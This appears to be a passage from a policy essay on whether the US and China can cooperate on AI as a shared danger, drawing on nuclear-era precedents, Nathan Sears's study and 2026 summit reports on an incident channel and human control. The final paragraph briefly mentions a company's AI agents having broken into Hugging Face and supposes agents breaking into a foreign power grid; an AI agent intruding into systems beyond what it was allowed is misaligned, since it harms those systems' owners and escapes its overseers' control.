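Security institutions have sometimes reduced dangers. In 1968 the Pentagon set strict limits on the probability of accidental nuclear detonation, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara sought the talks that led to the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. The Pentagon also funded the Nunn-Lugar program to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. But these successes came late. The treaty followed more than 25 years of nuclear competition, and Nunn-Lugar began only when the Soviet Union was collapsing.

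The political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten attempts to persuade the great powers that something threatened all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. *Against Aschenbrenner* summarizes his findings as showing that the attempts failed when governments cared more about protecting themselves from one another than about the shared threat. Four of the attempts, concerning the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons, at least partly succeeded.

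Ten cases cannot show that the framing decided the outcome. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer gave no country a military advantage, so cooperation was easier from the start. Biological weapons did, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. AI is more like biological weapons in this respect, so describing it as a danger to humanity may not be enough to get countries to cooperate.

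The United States and China have nevertheless begun to describe AI as a shared danger. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

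None of this commits either country to inspections or a budget, and the US government still publicly promotes an AI race. The incident channel could still be valuable, and it would cost very little. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, American officials would have to convince Beijing within hours that nobody had ordered an attack. They would need experts to work out what the agents had done and why, and the testing center is one of the few civilian offices where the government could employ them.
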